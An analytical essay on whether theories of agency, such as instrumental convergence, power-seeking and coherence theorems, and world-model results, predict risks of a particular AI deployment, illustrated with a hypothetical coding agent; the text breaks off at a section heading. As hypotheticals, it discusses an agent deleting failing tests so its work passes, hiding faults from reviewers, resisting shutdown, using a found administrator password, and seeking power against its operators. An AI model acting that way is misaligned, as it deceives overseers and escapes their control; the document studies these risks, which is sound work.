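# Whether general theories of agency predict which AI risks appear in a given deployment

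## What the theories claim and what a prediction about a deployment needs

A general theory of agency derives tendencies in a system's behaviour or internal organisation solely from the fact that the system pursues goals competently. The best-known example is the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation and gather resources, since it can achieve very little if it is switched off or has nothing to work with. Philosophers and computer scientists developed these theories mostly with hypothetical, very capable machines in mind. Anyone deciding whether an existing AI system is safe to use has a narrower question, which is what a particular model will do given its instructions, tools, permissions, users, tasks and supervision. The model and these conditions together make up a deployment. People disagree about how far the general theories help answer the narrower question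 and what has to be added to them first.

### Agents, goals, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. That definition covers thermostats, so writers on AI risk usually add that the system selects its actions for their expected results. A goal is the kind of result it selects for. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with something else.

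A policy is a complete rule for behaviour: for every situation the agent might meet, it fixes what the agent does there. The formal literature mostly pictures the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states plus rules for how each action moves the agent from one state to another. In that setting a policy is simply a function from states to actions. A reward function attaches a number to every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards along the path that each policy produces, shrinking later rewards by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

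value = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If γ is 0.9, a policy that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, while a policy that collects 5 immediately and nothing afterwards is worth 5. A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy is worth more. A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but these numbers represent preferences, including preferences between gambles. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

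Developers train a system with a reward function, and training produces a policy. Observers have to infer the system's goal, if it has one, and nothing in the definitions of these terms guarantees that the goal matches the reward.

### From basic drives to theorems

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that such systems would model and improve themselves, clarify their goals into utility functions, protect themselves, and acquire resources. He later gave a short version of the self-protection argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), which is that a robot with the goal of playing good chess can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

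Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its standard name, instrumental convergence. The idea is that some means serve so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) later proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The paper calls this seeking power, where power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, not necessarily control over people. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) tightened one of the earlier bounds, among other results. In a small example environment,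 it showed that at least three quarters of the ways of reassigning a reward function's values among the states favour avoiding shutdown, while the older proof had guaranteed only half. A separate family of results, the coherence theorems, links consistent preferences to maximising expected utility.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. An observer who knows the designers and trusts them to have built in the goal they intended can reason from that goal. An agent copied from a human brain may have kept human motives, which gives the observer another basis for prediction. An observer who knows almost nothing about the final goal can still reason from the means that nearly any goal would require. General theories of agency try to predict as much as possible from this third kind of reasoning. Their appeal is that they need so little information, which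 is also why they do not yield forecasts by themselves.

### Theory plus assumptions

Physics has the same difficulty. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, that a single hypothesis has no observable consequences until a scientist joins it to further claims about the surroundings, the instruments and so on. These further claims are auxiliary assumptions. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, writes out the logic, with T for the theory, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the observation:

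If T and A, then O. But not O. Therefore not both T and A.

At least one item on the list is false, but the observation does not show which. Some scientific claims can be refuted on their own. Enough recorded positions off the ellipse would refute Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, by contrast, yield a planetary orbit only after astronomers add other assumptions, for instance that only gravitational forces act on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than any of them.

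In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the calculations, by less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun, but astronomers never found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity, which replaced it in 1915, gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit.

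General theories of agency, like Newton's theory of gravity, predict what a particular system will do only when combined with assumptions about that system. For example, one claim is that an agent has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown whenever shutdown would frustrate its goal. To predict that a system will resist when an operator ends its session, one also has to assume that its goal extends past the end of the session, that it has information about the coming shutdown, and that it has some means of preventing it. Bostrom builds in the first assumption, since his argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future. A prediction based on the theorems of Turner and colleagues also requires the assumption that the trained system behaves roughly like an optimal policy. They proved their results for optimal policies in finite environments, and they note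 that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, although they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

If the system shuts down without resisting, the theory may still be right. Perhaps the goal ended with the session. Someone who thinks so could test the idea by giving the system a task that spans several sessions and ending one of them halfway through. Duhem left the choice of which assumption to give up to scientists' "good sense", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers little guidance. Astronomers made the same sensible move twice, proposing an unseen planet to explain an unexpected orbit. For Uranus they found Neptune, but for Mercury the proposed planet, Vulcan, did not exist. Whether evidence could ever count against the theories of agency themselves is a separate dispute.

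Even when a prediction comes true, several theories may fit the evidence. A system that resists shutdown might have reasoned that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. It might instead be imitating the many stories in its training data in which machines resist shutdown, in which case its behaviour is not evidence of instrumental reasoning.

### A coding agent, and three kinds of prediction about it

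Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on a language model rented from an AI developer. The agent has write access to the company's shared repository, which holds its code and the code's history. It can run programs from a command line and has limited internet access for downloading software packages and reading documentation. Engineers assign it tasks, and one of them reviews each change before it goes into the product.

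People make different kinds of claims about a system like this and don't always notice when they switch between them. Some claims describe a tendency across possible agents, such as the claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Such a claim requires no knowledge of the coding agent, but its strength depends on how reward functions are weighted. Turner and colleagues give equal weight to every reassignment of rewards among the states, and they acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of these in practice. How common a kind of reward function is under equal weighting can be very different from how likely someone is to write one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but a programmer could write one in a minute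 by putting all the reward on the game-over screen.

A conditional claim about one system is more specific. For example, if the coding agent's goal is to make the automated tests pass, deleting a failing test is easier than repairing the code, and nothing prevents the deletion, then the agent will delete the test. An engineer can check much of this claim in an afternoon by setting up the situation. The claim doesn't specify how often its conditions hold.

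The company's managers want to know the probability of harm over a period, such as the chance that the agent destroys customer data before the end of the year. Estimating this takes figures that no theory of agency contains. It also takes an inference from the population of possible agents to the coding agent, and a tendency in that population bears on the coding agent only if the process that produced that agent does not favour the exceptions. Turner and colleagues are careful to say that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

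### Capability, propensity, affordance and exposure

The managers' number depends on four things, which people often conflate when they talk about what an AI system "would do". Capability is what the system can do when given the task. Propensity is how likely it is to behave in a given way in a given situation. An affordance is something the deployment lets the system do, such as run code or send messages. Exposure is how often the deployment puts the system in a situation where the harmful behaviour could occur.

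A model's capabilities, its propensities and the situations a deployment puts it in can vary separately. A model may be able to write software that breaks into other computers and almost never do so unasked. A model with a strong propensity to delete inconvenient tests can't delete any in a chat window with no access to a repository. A behavior that occurs once in ten thousand situations will occur hundreds of times in a deployment that produces millions of them.

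A risk materialises when the harm happens, which requires all four to be present in the same episode and the safeguards to fail. If the coding agent tries to overwrite the main copy of the code and the repository's settings block the attempt, the behaviour has appeared but the risk has not materialised. The attempt is still good evidence about propensity. A year without such attempts is weak evidence of a low propensity if the tempting situation rarely arose.

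Here is how the pieces combine, with invented numbers. Suppose the coding agent handles 4,000 tasks a month, and in one task in 200, deleting a test would make the work look finished. That is 240 such situations a year. If the agent deletes the test in one of every 20, and reviewers miss one deletion in ten, each situation has a 0.5 per cent chance of putting a bad change into the product. If the situations are independent, the chance of at least one bad change in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁴⁰, or about 70 per cent. If the company makes the tests read-only for the agent, the chance of this particular harm drops to roughly zero, although the model and its propensity to delete tests are the same. A general theory of agency could help estimate only one of these inputs, the one-in-20 deletion rate, and perhaps help choose which situations to worry about.

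### What "this is a competent agent" leaves open

Now suppose an outsider has learned a single fact about the system at the software company, that it is a competent agent. The outsider still lacks the following:

- What its goal is. It could be to make the tests pass, to carry out what the engineer meant, or to win the reviewer's approval. Perhaps no stable goal persists from one task to the next. All of these are compatible with excellent code.
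- Whether more power is worth its price here. Bostrom himself makes this depend on the agent's situation: an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, and one without cheap means of gathering resources may find the effort not worth it. For a coding agent with a ten-minute repair to make, extra servers might be a pure distraction.
- What happens to be lying around, for example a forgotten password in a configuration file, or an approved website that also accepts uploads.
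- What form the behaviour would take. Even where an agent recognises convergent reasons, Bostrom cautions, its specific actions need not be easy to predict.
- How many tasks it handles, how closely anyone reads the changes, and how quickly the company could undo a bad one.

An engineer at the company could find out several of these in a morning. The coding agent's goal is harder to determine, and it matters most for the theories because whether they apply to the agent depends on it.

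A result about most possible minds shows that a great many designs would behave badly if somebody built them. It could serve as an estimate of risk only if developers picked designs at random from the whole range, which they do not. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that although one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions without prior information, we do have such information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function (and may find that hard). Thorstad (2026), a sceptic, reaches a similar conclusion in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Building on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he argues that nobody can show that artificial agents will seek power in a troubling sense without substantive assumptions about those agents, including their architecture, capacity to learn and training environment.

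Such assumptions may well be true. Training might favour far-reaching goals, customers might pay extra for agents that pursue long projects unsupervised, and development might move too fast for anyone to correct a small error early. But each of these is an empirical claim, and someone has to establish it on its own evidence before a statement about what most competent agents would do gives us reason to expect anything of the coding agent.

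## From competent behaviour to an agent inside: coherence and world-model theorems

An outsider who knows only that the coding agent is competent does not know what its goal is. Two bodies of theory are attempts to infer more from competence alone. According to the older one, a sufficiently capable system will act as though it were maximising expected utility, because otherwise it would keep losing things it values. The newer one consists of theorems on what a system must have learned about its surroundings to succeed at many different tasks.

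### The argument from exploitation

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent for each swap it regards as an improvement. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a cent, then B for C and another cent, then A for B and a third cent. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump because the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left.

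The agent can lose out even when nobody is trying to cheat it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Jose to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes time taking taxis in a circle. In both cases the agent follows a dominated strategy, which means another strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The first agent could have kept both A and the three cents. Any consistent ranking of the options prevents the loss. There are six such rankings of three options, leaving out ties, and as Yudkowsky acknowledges, the argument gives no reason to pick one over another.

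The philosopher Elliott Thornley, a critic of the argument, sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) roughly like this:

1. There are theorems, the coherence theorems, by which an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

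People who use the argument usually go on to claim that such agents will look goal-directed in the ordinary sense, gather resources and resist shutdown. This is the claim the software company would care about.

### What the theorems prove

The best-known of the theorems is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with a stated probability for each outcome. One can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

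- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

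That theorem doesn't involve exploitation or dominated strategies. Thornley examines the other theorems people cite and finds a gap each time. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. For example, someone who is 60 per cent sure it will rain and 60 per cent sure it won't might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1. The complete class theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

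Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill the gap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published one for each of the four conditions in 2022. These arguments are not theorems, because they rest on further assumptions about how the agent behaves. Three of them also assume the remaining condition, completeness, so they would not apply to an agent that violates it, and Thornley thinks an advanced agent could violate it.

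Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because an indifferent person would choose the egg once the dollar was added. An agent with such a gap might swap an egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without either swap going against its preferences. It can easily avoid this by never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it keeps the album after giving up the egg and the dollar, because it likes the egg alone less than the egg with the dollar. Thornley argues that the rule blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that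 its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from its later choices.

Gaps like this could even be useful. If the coding agent had one between stopping now and stopping in an hour, a small benefit from the extra hour would not give it a reason to prevent shutdown.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* tests a precise version of the missing theorem, for games in which a single player takes infinitely many turns. The conjecture was that every strategy that does not maximise a utility function is dominated by another strategy, and it is false in general. Some defenders use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result of the form "if an agent avoids this kind of self-defeat, we can describe it in that way". There are many such results, but they don't show that competence alone makes an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

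### Would anybody run the pump?

The claim that advanced systems won't follow dominated strategies is a forecast, and it could fail because nobody offers the trades that would exploit them or because the losses are too small to matter. The philosopher Adam Bales raises doubts of this kind in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* At the software company, engineers give the coding agent tasks and don't trade with it. The nearest thing to a money pump there would be an agent that replaces one software library with another, the second with a third, and the third with the first, using up computing time at every step. An engineer would notice that fairly quickly, but an inconsistency that no task brings out could persist for as long as the agent is in use.

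An exploited agent may also have no reason to change. It valued each swap at more than the cent it paid. It could regret losing three cents or be satisfied with three improvements, and its preferences don't determine which. If it does decide to change, it still has to work out which of the three preferences to drop.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if the arguments don't strictly entail such behaviour. The research group AI Impacts takes a similar position in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, where the pressure depends on the system already being at least minimally goal-directed.

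Training could supply such pressure without any trader. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's attempts and adjust it towards whatever scored well. If they score a coding agent on whether the software works at the end, runs that go in circles will tend to do worse. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study models that learned from existing data to produce one action after another. Steering these models only by conditioning them on a goal leaves a structural fault, which they call incoherence. They prove that retraining the models on their own actions with reinforcement learning reduces this incoherence and improves the return. Incoherence in this sense differs from circular preferences, so the result supports the general idea that training can make behaviour more consistent, but it doesn't show that training produces an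 expected-utility maximiser. How consistent trained models are when they fail is a separate, empirical question.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a deeper problem with the conclusion in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as long as the function can depend on the whole history of what happens. For any policy, one such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility. By this standard, a program that types the letter q forever maximises expected utility, and so does the agent that paid three cents to get back to A, if it values going round in a circle above everything else.

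The natural fix is to assume that utility depends only on outcomes, so that holding A is worth the same however the agent came to hold it. Paying to trade A away and end up with A again is then a mistake. But this assumption is an extra premise that no coherence theorem provides.

Defenders reply that nobody will train an agent to value going round in circles. Developers reward working software, so they will tend to get systems that care about whether the software works. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on facts about training, so anyone who accepts it should ask how the developer trained the coding agent. Besides, a system that habitually takes sensible steps might earn as much reward as one that pursues outcomes.

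Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to define goal-directedness so that some behaviour fails the test. They score a policy π by comparing two ways of coming across it:

G(π) = (chance of drawing π by picking a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it) ÷ (chance of drawing π by picking a policy at random)

If π turns up a thousand times more often by the first method, its score is 1,000. A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few places, because ordinary goals tend to concern a few outcomes rather than every step. In small random environments with ten states and four actions, simple classifiers learned to distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one state, which optimised policies did less often.

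They also tried this on a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies on every token (roughly, every word fragment) of a set of maths solutions, and other copies on one random token per solution. A classifier given the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even for copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. But this is far from finding a goal, because the classifier detected how much of each text had counted in training, and training on one token per solution doesn't in itself make a model far-sighted.

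The coherence argument predicts only that the coding agent will not waste much effort undoing its own changes if its developer trained it hard on finished work. This holds whether the agent wants to repair the fault or just to please the reviewer.

### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent inside?

A system's behaviour may be well described as maximising utility even if nothing inside the system stores or consults a utility function. In 2024 the researcher Alex Altair wrote about whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like organisation inside, which he calls the agent structure problem. A system organised like an agent would have something like a model of the world, a representation of its goal, and a process that searches for actions the model predicts will achieve the goal.

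Whether a system searches for plans or relies on habits affects what it is likely to do in unfamiliar situations. A system that searches for plans may find a route to its goal that nobody has seen it take, such as a way round a permission that an engineer has just tightened. A system that relies on habits is more likely to get stuck or do something useless.

Without further conditions, competent behaviour does not imply an agent inside. A lookup table that listed the right action for every possible sequence of observations would behave exactly like a planner. No real system can work this way, because covering every sequence of a hundred yes-or-no observations would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. Real systems must produce competent behaviour with something much smaller. Planning is one way to do this, and a large collection of rules of thumb might be another. It remains open which conditions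 rule out the rules of thumb.

### What an agent with many goals must know

There is more progress on one part of the problem, the model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people use "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean something exact, a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Their theorem has these assumptions:

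- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment and does not act at random.
- It receives a goal as an input. The goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have.

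If P is the true probability that some action leads from one particular state to another, then anyone who knows the agent's policy can work out an estimate of P with an error no larger than

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1), the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals with 50 subgoals, and about 0.03 if it can handle 500. Long goals can make up for a poor success rate. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode the probability to within about 0.03 if its goals run to 5,000 subgoals. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the allowed error with 50 subgoals and δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might never have learned that the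 event can happen.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often an unreliable software test passes. They tell the agent to bring about either at most 60 passes in 100 runs or more than 60, and watch which result it pursues. If the agent is competent, its choice shows which result is more likely. They then move the threshold until the choice flips, and use that threshold to estimate the pass rate. The method doesn't require access to the agent's internals or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive.

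This is an advantage over the older theorems. Savage's theorem, for instance, constructs a utility function and beliefs from an agent's preferences, but the beliefs need not match anything in the world. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random, though such an agent has learned nothing.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only has to achieve results that follow immediately from its next action, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

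They also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on varying amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for agents that don't meet the assumptions, although the environment was far smaller than a software repository.

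### Coping with changed surroundings

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that keep performing well when their surroundings change. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without a period of trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of the kind they consider, an agent that does well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. The approximation becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the best possible.

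The set of changes has to be very large, including interventions on every variable in the environment, although the agent may know which change has occurred. The theorem also covers only decisions, such as classifying an image or predicting a price, that don't alter the parts of the environment that matter for the result. The coding agent edits the repository it works in, so the theorem as it stands does not apply to it. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it, since the restriction mostly serves to simplify the proofs.

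Causal knowledge includes more than the world model in the 2025 theorem. For example, warnings might pile up in a server's log when the server slows down. An agent pursuing various goals on that server may only need to know that the two go together. But if an engineer switches off the logging, an agent that mistook the warnings for the cause would expect the server to speed up. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

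### What follows for the coding agent

If the coding agent reliably finishes many kinds of long tasks in the company's repository, the 2025 theorem gives us reason to expect its policy to contain a good deal of information about how the repository responds to its actions, including what happens when it deletes a failing test. If it also keeps working well after the engineers reorganise their systems, it has probably learned something about causes. We can't deduce either conclusion, because the agent sees only part of its environment, which keeps changing. Two papers from 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and *What Capable Agents Must Know*, pursue theorems for agents with incomplete information, which is closer to the coding agent's situation.

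The managers should not assume the agent knows about rare events. If a clean-up script wipes a shared folder once every few hundred runs, the agent could have an excellent record and no idea that this can happen. It might then destroy data out of ignorance, without having a bad goal.

The theorem also does not show whether the agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes one. Researchers have to examine a system's internals to find out whether it plans this way. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activations, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model therefore used this representation, though only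 to predict legal moves.

We also can't infer an agent's goal from its world model. In the 2025 theorem the goal is one of the inputs, and Richens and Everitt prove that someone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for any goal definable in the same environment. The knowledge the coding agent uses to repair the fault would be just as useful for hiding it from the reviewer. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a separate problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. According to Richens and colleagues, even someone who knows exactly how the environment works must know an agent's optimal policy in several different environments to fully determine its reward function. The company has only one repository, and its agent probably doesn't behave optimally there.

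## Instrumental convergence: from what would be useful to what will be done

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to yield predictions even when nobody knows an agent's goal. It holds that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He proposes five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

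The dispute is mostly about the word "therefore".

### Three claims in one thesis

Thorstad finds two separate claims in Bostrom's sentence and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for an AI catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: several values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.
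- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Thorstad's example is robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization concerns what would help a goal, while Goal Pursuit concerns what agents do, and agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. The third claim also needs a premise about degree, since most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone wants total control over humanity. He adds that most people find the prospect of such control unappealing and aren't deterred only by the expectation that they would fail.

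An administrator's password would likewise help the coding agent with almost any task. Whether the agent looks for one depends on what else it cares about, such as staying within its permissions. Even if it used one to finish a repair, that would fall far short of trying to run the company.

One could object that people get their scruples from evolution and upbringing, and that an artificial agent need not have any. That is possible, but the argument then depends heavily on the absence of scruples, which convergence does not establish. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues for a version of convergence, concedes a related point: "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". This is a response to Gallow, whose draft *Instrumental Convergence?* assumes for the sake of argument that, without careful planning, a superintelligent agent's desires are like a random draw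 from all possible desires. *The Veto Variable* summarises his view as being that even this assumption yields only a bias towards certain choices.

### More useful than what?

Goal Realization, the part of the thesis that looks uncontroversial, depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this doesn't specify what to compare the action with.

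Doing nothing doesn't work as the baseline for judging whether an action promotes a goal. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it unless he pesters the employer. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Other baselines have problems too. Sharadin instead compares two actions, so that doing one rather than the other promotes a goal if it makes success more likely.

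The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. If the alternative is acquiring none, the claim is plausible but not very alarming, because an agent will rarely face that choice. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, the claim would be alarming, but Sharadin thinks it is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

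Bostrom had already described a case that challenges this. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips, and has made them, could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but still something. By the same reasoning, a million dollars might slightly improve one's chances of getting the gum, so "as likely" may be too strong for an agent that is never quite certain. But on Bostrom's account, the agent keeps checking only as long as no other action has higher expected utility, and after a few rounds almost any downside would outweigh the benefit. Sharadin likewise suspects that any such reasons for extreme acquisition are very weak.

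### How misaligned would an agent have to be?

Many writers try to support the catastrophic claim by appealing to misalignment, which means roughly that a system has goals people would not want it to have. They argue that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad replies that the two premises require different degrees of misalignment. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The second premise requires much more severe misalignment. An agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm, which he calls rapid swamping. It is much less obvious that developers will build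 and release agents like these than slightly misaligned ones.

The usual evidence comes from two kinds of training failure. In reward mis-specification, developers reward a stand-in for what they want. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when placed in an environment with plenty of keys. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen and may escape detection. He objects that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misgeneralisation his third claim requires.

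He adds that language models understand instructions and morality far better than these systems did. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

I don't think that exchange can carry much weight.

 

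The model recognised an atrocity when a question described one. The exchange did not test what a model does halfway through a long task, with tools, when the harmful shortcut is less shocking and nobody asks about it. A system can also understand a moral rule and give it little weight, as the orthogonality thesis allows. But Thorstad's other point still holds, because the examples of a bucket and some keys don't show that AI would disempower humanity without a further argument.

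A better reply is that his third claim is that such behaviour is likely, but people may have good reason to worry about it even if it is unlikely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives reasoning that supports this reply. Suppose agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and developers find it hard to verify an agent's goals before release. Then nobody should be extremely confident before release that a new agent lacks this tendency. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of 50 new frontier models had an independent 1 per cent chance of severe misalignment, the chance that at least one would be severely misaligned would be about 40 per cent.

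The reply is a good argument for caution about systems that could do irreversible damage, but the 1 per cent figure still needs a defence. If a system hasn't been proven safe, the risk could be one in a hundred or one in a million, and Thorstad's objections bear on which figure to use. Tarsney thinks it unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard. The reply also gives the software company no forecast for its coding agent, which could not disempower humanity however bad its goals were.

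### What has to be in place before an agent seeks power

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks what must be true of an agent and its situation before it "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks or keeps power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He admits that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence, and now sets out prerequisites concerning agency, motivation and incentives.

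Agency requires that the system can make plans and choose between them, and that this planning drives what it does. A language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their consequences. The system must also consider a rogue plan, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out.

To have a motive for seeking power, an agent must care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help.

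Carlsmith expects systems that meet these conditions, or come close, to arrive by default, because companies want AI that can plan and carry out long projects. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short. He is also less sure about incentives, where the agent compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. The rogue option may succeed or fail. If it succeeds, the agent gets a pay-out, meaning the power it ends up with and the circumstances in which it has to use it. To get there it must follow a path, meaning everything it has to do on the way. Its choice then depends on its estimate of the chance of success and on four attitudes:

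- satisfaction: how good the best non-rogue option is by the agent's own lights
- ambition: how much it values the pay-out
- inhibition: how much it dislikes what the path requires
- failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeds, she will have to leave her normal life behind and live abroad under a new identity. She would have to lie and steal to do it, and the police may catch her if she fails. She may also like her job. The usefulness of the money is only one of the considerations in her decision.

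### One agent in two deployments

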